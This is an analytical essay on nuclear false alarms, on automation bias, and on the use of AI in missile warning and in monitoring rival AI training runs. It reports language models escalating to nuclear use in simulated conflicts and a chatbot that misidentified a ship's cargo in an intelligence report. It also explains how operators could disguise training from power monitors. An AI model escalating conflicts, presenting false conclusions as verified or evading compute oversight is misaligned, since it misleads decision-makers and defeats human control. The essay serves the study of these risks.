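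According to a chronology published by the National Security Archive, at 2:53 the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported indications of submarine-launched missiles, although these had not come from the sensors or the four main command posts. Nobody has explained the error. Under worse circumstances, officers might have taken the report for confirmation from a separate source.

An official account of June 3, also published by the National Security Archive, concludes that the staff performed well and "in accordance with established directives." Podvig sees the directives as part of the problem. The checklists had no option for equipment that officers plainly could not trust. Although everyone knew on June 6 that NORAD's computers were producing false numbers, SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft and waited 13 minutes after the conference ended before calling off the alert. As Brown said,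 the officers recognized the errors within minutes on both days, but their procedures delayed the response.

Counting the remaining barriers can also mislead, because not all of them were independent. A chart of notification procedures from the National Security Archive shows that if NORAD rated a threat "medium or high," a Threat Assessment Conference would immediately become a Missile Attack Conference. The step that brought in the president therefore depended heavily on NORAD's assessment. In November the false attack appeared on NORAD's own screens. Its officers later told Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Had they been less sure, the conference would have been escalated immediately, and the president would have had to decide on the basis of the same assessment.

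The record on repeated errors mostly supports Sagan. Brown told Carter in November that a recurrence was impossible, but test data entered the live system twice the following March. On March 14, eight days after the second lapse, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the earlier alarms. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) examined five programs to modernize NORAD's data processing and communications and found that no phase of any of them was in operation after almost eight years of development.

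But NORAD did learn some lessons quickly. It launched no fighters in June 1980, and it soon had its separate test computer. The return of the chip error on June 6 does little to show that NORAD failed to learn, because engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, though they made the mistake of doing so while the computers were still sending data to SAC.

### The same alarm on a worse day

Sagan challenged the optimists mainly by asking what would have happened if the same false alarms had come during a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. According to the National Security Archive, he thought jumpier officials might have launched the bombers "or worse." Wright similarly argues that errors and confusion may one day combine in a way that officers cannot sort out in the few minutes they have.

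The November 1979 false alarm would have been harder to dismiss during a Soviet missile test. The officers' simplest reason for rejecting it was that the satellites had detected no launches, and during a test they would have detected some. An officer could still have seen that a few missiles from a familiar test area did not match a mass attack, but would have had little time to separate the real launches from the false ones. In March 1980, the officers who dealt with the real launches described by Odom needed five minutes for those alone. That exercise took place eight days after test data had last entered the live system. The two events would have had to fall within the same few minutes to cause this confusion, which was unlikely in any particular year but not far-fetched.

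During a crisis, the sensors would have shown the same thing as on a quiet day, and the reasons for thinking an alarm was false would have been just as good. But officers might have been less willing to accept them, and commanders might have taken stronger precautions that the Soviets could see. A defender of the system can reply that NORAD would be unlikely to run a risky test during a confrontation. That would have prevented the November alarm, but a chip could still have failed during a crisis.

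The Cuban missile crisis undermines even the first half of this reply. False warnings occurred during the crisis, some involving NORAD, and the National Security Archive writes that they remained virtually unknown for many years. On October 28, 1962, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile launched from Cuba that would hit near Tampa, Florida. Its operators had been running a tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. NORAD realized the report was false when the predicted moment of impact passed without an explosion.

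That morning had nearly every element of Sagan's counterfactual: a test, a real object and a severe crisis. No war followed, which supports the optimists. But the alarm ended because people waited for the predicted impact, and a country that launches on warning gives up that check.

### Petrov's shift and Perroots's advice

Chatham House puts more weight on individuals. It examined past cases for "critical nodes," moments when a different decision could have changed the outcome. In 1983 Petrov, an engineer, was on duty by chance, covering for a sick colleague. Bruce Blair, who met him, believed Petrov had not been conditioned to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

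Another of its cases began with a NATO exercise rather than a warning system. In November 1983, the exercise, Able Archer-83, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces raised their readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed this, but when his commander asked whether American forces should raise theirs, he advised against it. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that he had acted on "instinct, not informed guidance." Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known what he found out afterward.

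The American intelligence warning network had raised no alarm about the Soviet preparations, so Perroots did not know their full scale. This failure of a safeguard may have helped keep the situation calm. That was luck by the definition above, because nobody would design a system to work that way. But scholars still dispute whether Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent, so it is hard to say how much danger there was.

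These cases don't show that officers should ignore procedure and trust their instincts. Petrov and Perroots are famous because their judgments turned out well, but an officer who dismissed a real attack would also have been trusting his instincts. Petrov's sick colleague might also have noticed that five missiles were too few, but nobody knows. Petrov was on duty by luck. As a safeguard, a military can require every shift to include people who understand the equipment, and let them report their doubts.

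### Why survival is weak evidence

None of these alarms led to nuclear war, but that could easily be true even if the danger had been considerable. Calculations by Barrett and colleagues showed that the years without an accidental war rule out only a very high yearly risk.

Most of the false alarms that ended safely tested only the first barrier, so their number is weaker evidence for the safeguards as a whole than it seems. Duty officers resolved thousands of detections in 1979 and 1980, which is good evidence that they could handle ordinary ones. Only four alarms in those years reached a Threat Assessment Conference. If one in five alarms at that level would wrongly go on to the president, the chance that all four would stop short is still 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so four successes are quite compatible with a poor barrier.

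The last barrier is the American president's judgment in a Missile Attack Conference. No such conference has ever met, so nobody knows how well a president would judge a false alarm in one.

The details of a near miss are more informative than its ending. It is reassuring when officers use three separate sensors to reject an alarm in two minutes, but an alarm that lasts half an hour, or ends because of who happened to be on shift, is a reason to change something, even though neither caused a war.

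### Memoirs, secrecy and the released documents

Memoirs and later retellings tend to make the alarms more dramatic, as in Gates's story of Brzezinski's telephone call and Kimball's account of a full alert in November 1979. In Russia, PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) asks whether the Petrov story is fact or fiction and calls it a very popular plot in the Western media.

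Secrecy mostly has the opposite effect, because it hides incidents altogether. Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, a list that relies on Sagan's book, warns that many false alarms on both sides probably remain unreported or classified. The display errors of May 28, 1980, were not public until the National Security Archive disclosed them in 2012. Even then, the Archive had only a heavily censored copy of Brown's memo, without the numbers of missiles, and was still trying to obtain NORAD's own report on the November alarm. Hart and Goldwater also wrote a classified version of their report, and readers of the public version cannot tell what it leaves out.

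Secrecy can also make an incident seem worse. Without a reliable record, there is nothing to check the most dramatic account against, as with some of the claims about Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket.

The American documents released since 2012 have weakened some claims about the false alarms and strengthened others. In his November 1979 report, released in full in 2013, Brown wrote that no nuclear force had gone on higher alert, which weakened the claim that the United States had come close to a launch. The papers on March and June 1980 strengthened the case that errors recurred despite official assurances, and revealed how often NORAD had denied an attack before the conferences ended. Odom's memos, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, added to the record the October 1979 call and officials' doubts about its cause. Most of this came too late for Sagan's book, although he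 had collected some of the papers himself and later gave them to the Archive.

No comparable set of Soviet documents is public. Semi-official Russian accounts mention other false alarms only briefly, including one in the 1970s that apparently resembled the "training tape" alarm at NORAD.

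## How much of the judgment to give to machines

Computers were involved in every alarm described so far. They compared heat signatures, calculated impact points and, in 1983, rated a false alarm as highly reliable. Governments now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) for more of this work, mainly software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Whether that is wise depends on the task, because a program that is excellent at telling a rocket from a sunlit cloud may be useless for telling a test launch from an attack.

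### Four jobs, from raw data to a response

A machine can clean the sensor data, classify the event, advise people on what it means, or decide on a response. The first three jobs roughly match the three checks, and the fourth comes after them.

| Job | What machines do now | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean the data** | Process the sensors' signals automatically | Spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor |
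| **Classify the event** | Detect and track possible launches, for operators to interpret | Use speed, shape and altitude to reject false tracks |
| **Advise on its meaning** | Predict where a missile will land; people do the rest | Combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections |
| **Decide on a response** | Nothing in the United States; the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system | An American version of the Soviet system |

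*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls the existing American systems semi-automated because they still rely on operators to assess a possible threat. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the U.S. Space Force that would reject false tracks. By September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for a system to find connections that analysts might miss between intelligence sources.

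Some of these ideas are old. Agahi says AI could be used to compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, but in 1980 Hart and Goldwater described computers that already did this. Machine-learning software would use more data and make finer distinctions. Other countries are working on similar systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) described how the United States, Russia and China were using AI in nuclear operations.

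The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the Soviet leadership, and if there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. In 2019 two American scholars, Lowther and McGiffin, argued that the United States should develop a dead hand of its own.

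### What machines could do better

Raising a sensor's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, while better classification can reduce false alarms for the same rate of missed attacks. The imaginary sensor in the earlier probability calculations detected 95 percent of attacks and gave two serious false alarms a year. Suppose that learning software removes nine in ten of those false alarms but also one in a hundred of the real detections. The sensor still detects 94 percent of attacks, and an alarm on a crisis day is about 94 percent likely to be true, up from 63 percent. Raising the threshold made alarms about as credible, but the sensor then missed one attack in five.

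Faster analysis would help most with submarine-launched missiles. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, a false alarm about such missiles has a 40 percent chance of lasting longer than the time American leaders have to decide. If AI halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, that chance would fall to 16 percent under the same formula. For ICBMs the chance is already well below 1 percent, so there is little to gain.

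Faster software saves time only if analysis causes the delay. The alert of June 3, 1980, lasted so long mainly because of procedures that faster software would not have changed. Leaders may also come to expect quicker decisions, which would use up the time saved.

Machines would also be useful for some clerical work. A program that compared every radar track with a list of announced launches could have shown Russian officers in 1995 that the rocket from Andøya matched a Norwegian notice, if someone had entered the notice. A simple database could thus have helped to interpret an event, which is supposedly the hardest job for a machine. Software that looks for odd readings might also have flagged the 2s that appeared in NORAD's messages in June 1980, but the ordinary error check that the designers left out would have done the same.

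### Too few attacks to learn from

Machine-learning software needs examples of what it is meant to recognize. Engineers have plenty of data on faulty sensors, and the sensors have observed test launches and space launches for decades, but they have never recorded a nuclear missile attack. Software can train on simulated attacks, but these include only what their designers thought of.

The shortage makes it hardest to show that a filter will not suppress a real attack. In the example above, the filter removed one real detection in a hundred. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need to run the filter on about 300 real attacks and see it let every one through. Test launches can partly substitute for real attacks, but an attacker would probably launch many missiles at once, perhaps of a type never flown in view of the sensors, while trying to blind the satellites.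 False alarms are easier to count, so a developer can show fairly quickly that the filter removes them, but how often it would suppress a real attack could remain unknown.

The false alarms have also tended to come from conditions that nobody had prepared for. September 1983 was Oko's first autumn in service, so the operational record available for training software would have included few reflections like the one that probably caused the false alarm. According to a summary by the Russian news outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues in the journal *Survival* that even a slight departure from standard procedure can paralyze or deceive an AI system. His evidence is weak because it relies on CAPTCHA tests (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and ChatGPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, and neither has much to do with tracking missiles. Still, developers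 cannot test even a much better program on an event that nobody has imagined.

Software can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando writes that the Greenland radar's 1960 warning, which the moon caused, came with a stated probability of 99.9 percent. Such a score reflects how closely a signal matches what the program recognizes as a missile. It doesn't account for the chance that something the designers never considered caused the signal, which is why officers learned so little from "high confidence" at Mount Hebo or from the top rating on Petrov's console.

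An enemy that learned how a warning system filters out false alarms could try to make its missiles resemble the tracks that the filter rejects. Deception can also make people doubt true information. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Officers who expect fakes may reject a false alarm sooner, but they may also reject a real warning.

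Combining all the sensors in one program could also create a new common-cause failure, since one software error could produce matching false tracks from the satellite and radar data. The remedy, which worked in 1979 and 1980, is to keep a direct feed that bypasses the program and train officers to use it.

### Experiments on people and automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make an officer's confirmation of an alarm almost worthless as evidence, even though the procedure still includes a person. If officers confirm every true alarm and one false alarm in twenty, their confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. If they confirm every true alarm but also nine false alarms in ten because the computer reports high confidence, it multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

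In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured how people respond to advice from AI systems. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most.

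If duty officers behave the same way, those who take a short introductory course on a new system could trust it more than those who take none. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. Officers might be more careful because they train for years and know what a mistake could lead to, though seeing the system give correct results every day might reduce that care. No published experiment has tested officers with a convincing false alarm in a real command post, and Petrov, who distrusted software he had helped refine, is only one case.

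Schwartz and Horowitz studied the last of the four jobs, deciding on a response. They asked whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions. Participants read one of three versions of the warning, assigned at random: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

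Participants found explicit threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation added to this effect in all three samples, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent." The argument that automation makes threats more credible goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A leader who threatens nuclear war might back down because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a machine will carry it out unless someone has programmed it not to.

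The automated threat also had drawbacks for Russia in the scenario. Compared with the ambiguous threat, it made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and favor nuclear disarmament less. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the MPs did not. This difference is worrying because politicians would have to weigh the danger.

The experiment suggests that a government might automate its launch system to frighten others, even if the system were bad at recognizing an attack. But the experiment measured reactions to a written scenario, so it cannot show how a government would behave in a real crisis. It also does not support automation, which Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly decline to recommend.

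Keeping the decision with people has its own problems. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and could choose instead to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. Support fell only to 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million.

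The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. All the casualty figures were accurate within the scenario. Slovic and Lin conclude that better information cannot by itself ensure good judgment, and that it also matters which options appear on a leader's screen. Any staff officer who prepares a list of options has this influence, but software that generates options quickly would have it many times over.

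### Would a machine in Petrov's place have started a war?

Orlando uses the 1983 alarm to argue for human judgment. In his account, standard procedure required Petrov to report the five missiles to his superiors, who would almost certainly have ordered a launch, and he prevented this by doing nothing. Orlando claims that a machine would have followed the procedure. But the evidence about Soviet policy makes a launch doubtful even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The claim about the machine also leaves open what it would have been programmed to do and where its output would have gone.

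| The machine's rule | Who or what receives the output | Likely result in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm any alarm with the top rating | The General Staff | A confirmed warning, which radar would have contradicted about ten minutes later |
| Confirm any alarm with the top rating | The missiles themselves | A launch |
| Confirm only a massive attack | The General Staff | A report of a probable false alarm |
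| Confirm only if radar agrees | The General Staff | No confirmation |
| Act only after nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with leaders, as Perimeter did | An official in a bunker | No action |

Only the machine in the second row would have started a war by itself, and no country is known to have connected a warning computer directly to its missiles. The machine in the first row would have been dangerous at a time of international tension, but people would still have had to decide whether to launch.

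A program could even have reproduced Petrov's best argument, that five missiles were too few for a first strike. If a real first strike had a 1 percent chance of showing five or fewer launches by that point, and a false alarm had a 90 percent chance, the small number alone would cut the probability of an attack on a crisis day from 63 percent to about 2 percent. The calculation is simple, but somebody has to think of the rule before the alarm. The rule would also fail, as Petrov's reasoning would have, if the five missiles had been launched by accident.

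Orlando's argument is still partly right. A machine was already assessing the warning that night, and it was wrong. Petrov doubted it partly because he knew things about the system that nobody had put into the software. An automated replacement built by the same engineers would probably have had the same fault. This supports having a knowledgeable person check the machine. It is much weaker evidence that any person would have done better, since an officer who simply trusted the display would have sent the same message as the machine in the first row.

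Orlando also cites simulated conflicts in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tended to escalate even in neutral scenarios and in rare cases chose to use nuclear weapons. Those results are a reason not to let such a model choose a response, but they have little bearing on whether different software should classify a radar track.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The clearest recent case of AI producing a false alarm comes from outside missile warning. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources, reported that the US military made plans to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were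 preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with AI. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not learn what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

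One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war." The second claim is one person's opinion about how China would have responded to a boarding, and nobody can test it. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN. An unnamed Defense Department official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* neither confirmed nor denied the incident, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs."

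Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* adds that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate, and that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The story is plausible and detailed, and four people described the planned interception to CNN, but their accounts are the only public evidence so far.

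If the story is accurate, the report failed the first check because it did not match the intelligence it was supposed to summarize. The chatbot's mistake was hard to notice because, like NORAD's corrupted line checks in June 1980, it arrived in a standard format that military officers had learned to trust. As in 1980, officials caught it by going back to the underlying data. They could do so while a ship was under way at sea, but an officer with a missile warning would have had only minutes.

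CNN's sources also said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for verifying the results. Several said that young analysts who had grown up with such tools were more likely to trust them uncritically. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding if people can use AI often without knowing much about it.

A rule could require each intelligence report to mark any claim that AI produced and link it to the original intelligence, so the next reader could check it quickly. This would be more achievable than the standards the senators wanted, which were meant to ensure that no report contains AI-generated errors. Their goal is as unrealistic as Brezhnev's demand in 1979 for an end to all false alarms.

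In their letter, the senators named a second case, the February 28 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Agahi reports killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI without checking the intelligence, and the senators cited reports of a targeting platform with outdated map data. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, attributes the strike to two failures that investigators found: officials missed an analyst's note, and computer systems did not exchange data. On that account, the lost information matters at least as much as the AI. Similarly, the Norwegian launch notice of 1994 apparently never reached the radar crew.

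### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of either statement.

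The American and Chinese promise covers only the decision, so a president who decides alone on the basis of a false warning from an AI system would still keep it. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers actions that inform the decision, which clearly include a missile warning. But it requires only that a human take part, so an officer who accepts nine false alarms in ten would satisfy it. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 came with a framework that barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human from the same actions. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, and the three senators criticized the revocation in their letter.

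The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the international consensus encouraging but nonbinding, and argues that it distracts from the greater risk of false confidence in the information that leaders see. The association wants governments to examine every part of the process, including ordinary military sensors and platforms outside the nuclear command system. The false report about the Chinese ship came from one such source. Such an error could influence a nuclear decision as evidence of an enemy's intentions. According to Blair, NORAD once gave such evidence as much weight as data from a satellite or a radar.

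Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that if AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear what human control still means. In an example from Slovic and Lin, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during a military exercise, but a worried official takes the movement for possible preparations for an attack. A rule about who may order a launch would not prevent this misreading.

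Williams proposes fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. They would have to cover AI in all nuclear-armed countries. She warns that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. NORAD's history suggests that this assumption was never very safe, even without AI.

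Reviewers could still check whether officers can see the sensor data without the AI's interpretation and whether two supposedly separate confirmations depend on the same software. They could also insert false alarms into exercises, on computers with no connection to the live system, and count how many the officers accept. That would give a government its first real measurement of automation bias in its own command posts. A foreign government could not confirm the result, just as it cannot confirm that a rival has kept its promise of human control.

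## Applying the checks to alerts about rival AI projects

Governments that fear a rival's progress in AI may one day have to judge alerts from compute monitoring, which means watching chips, data centers or power use for signs of large AI training runs. Training is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Both run on the same chips, often in the same buildings, so an analyst who detects a busy data center still has to find out what it is doing.

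### Why a state might act on an alert

One reason to monitor rival AI projects would be an agreement that limits training, since a country that accepted a limit would want to know if a rival secretly exceeded it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the loosest is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

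States might also act without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others. Its rivals would foresee this and distrust promises of restraint, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

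A later defense of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), argues that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide underground easily and most developers have lax security. Its main example of something that would justify sabotage is a large fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation of AI without human help. The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities.

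False alarms are more dangerous under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait for the first explosion before responding. Under MAIM, a government has to act before the rival's project succeeds, when it has only a warning. The closest nuclear equivalent is a first strike based on intelligence that the enemy is about to attack.

### Objections about detection and misreading

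The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the most direct objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the program and China retaliates. Arnold also describes the opposite error, in which American agencies miss a new model design and do nothing.

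Arnold doubts that chips and data centers are good measures of progress, because better algorithms can replace some hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. He adds that spying on a rival's laboratory can raise tensions, since the same access could be used to steal the technology.

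MIRI, an AI safety research institute, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that nobody can clearly define or monitor the line that would trigger sabotage. Automation of AI research advances in small steps, and no single step looks like a violation. MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it could detect only through those inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily.

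Other critics question whether the threat would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (Wildeford) compares the plan unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, where retaliation is more reliable and attackers are easier to identify.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke them, and to set up inspections and other forms of transparency. They are right that a frightened government might attack a data center even without a theory of deterrence. But this does not answer Arnold's objection, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects will feel more pressure to act on a doubtful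 alert. The plan depends on monitoring good enough to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and the research so far shows that this would be difficult.

### What monitors could observe

A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one satellite-image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

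**Chip location.** Inspectors can count chips on site, which is established but intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, in its 2026 feasibility ratings, considers such inspections possible now but too laborious for continuous monitoring. A less intrusive method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still classes this method as novel.

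**Power at the chip.** In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo measured the current of a single H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, the method could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not used to develop it. An inspector would need access to the inside of the servers to use it across a large data center.

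A meter on the building's main supply cable needs much less access. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that searches for a rhythm in the total power. In a large training run, the chips use more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the software tracks it over time with a method borrowed from sonar.

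The software detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, and raised false alarms in 1 percent of recordings with no training run. An operator could hide training by varying the amount of work in each cycle, which at its strongest hid it in up to 73 percent of the recordings. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing. But all the power data was simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other periodic work could cause false alarms.

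On-chip counters already record power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such records from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues cite a detection accuracy of 98.2 percent for this kind of data, falling to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised workloads. The operator also controls the hardware that produces the records and could falsify them.

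*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all network traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checks. The design is schematic, and nobody has yet shown that it works at a large site.

**Developer reports.** Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require companies to report how much computing they use. An inspector could test a report by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. Reruns help only at sites the inspector already knows about, but whistleblowers could reveal hidden data centers and work that a company left out of its report.

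Most of this research concerns known data centers, but a government that wanted to cheat could build a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Meter readings that show no training run at a declared site are therefore weak evidence that the country has no secret one elsewhere.

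### An unexplained rise in power

Suppose two countries have agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, and inspectors from one have installed a sealed power meter at a data center in the other. The operator has declared that the site runs only inference. One night the reading rises from 40 to 90 megawatts, and the monitoring software reports a pattern of power use typical of training.

**Does the display show what the sensors saw?** Engineers have to test the software with examples of hidden training, which may be simulated, as those of Kimpson and colleagues were. If a simulated run reached the live display, it would look convincing because it was designed to, like the false attack of November 1979. An analyst can compare the display with the meter's own reading and the electricity company's records. If neither shows the rise in power use, the fault is in the inspectors' computers.

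**Did the sensors detect a training run?** The meter could be badly calibrated, or a technician could have moved equipment from an unmetered supply cable to the metered one, raising the reading without changing the site's total consumption. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so if the site were really using another 50 megawatts, the cooling system would have to remove that much more heat. An infrared image could therefore independently confirm the increase in power use. It could not confirm the rhythm, because cooling equipment reacts far too slowly to follow second-to-second changes. To check the rhythm, the inspectors would need a second meter or a record of the network traffic.

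**Is it a banned training run?** Even if the rise and the rhythm in power use are both real, the operator may be training a model small enough to be legal, adjusting an existing model or stress-testing new chips. Further power readings would not settle the question, just as another radar could not have shown what the Norwegian rocket was for. The inspectors need to see the operator's records, talk to the staff and rerun some of the work.

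How long they have depends on the limit. Fifty megawatts would power about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 14 hours, so the run might be over before an inspection team had set out. It would take six days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 19 months to reach 10²⁷.

### How likely is a banned run?

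Bayes' rule also applies to alerts about rival AI projects. The 87 and 0.1 percent in the table come from the day-long simulated test by Kimpson and colleagues, so they are only assumptions for a real data center. All the other figures are invented.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Unexplained power rises at all monitored sites | 1,000 a year |
| Banned training runs among them | 1 |
| Chance that the software flags a banned run | 87% |
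| Chance that it flags a harmless rise, if look-alikes are rare | 0.1% |
| Chance that it flags a harmless rise, if look-alikes are common | 10% |
| Chance that an operator with a banned run fails an audit | 90% |
| Chance that an honest operator fails an audit | 5% |

Before the software analyzes the rhythm, the odds that a given rise is a banned run are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by 870 if look-alikes are rare, but by only 8.7 if they are common. A failed audit then multiplies the odds by 18.

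| Evidence | Look-alikes are rare | Look-alikes are common |
|---|---|---|
| **The software flags the rise** | 47% | 0.9% |
| **The operator also fails an audit** | 94% | 14% |

The same detector can therefore give a nearly even chance or a chance of less than 1 in 100, depending on how much harmless work resembles a banned run. The second column is probably closer to the truth for an agreement that permits smaller training runs, because legal training has the same rhythm as illegal training. Shorter recordings would produce many more false alarms. If inspectors tested every five-minute recording from 500 sites with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, they would get about 1,440 a day.

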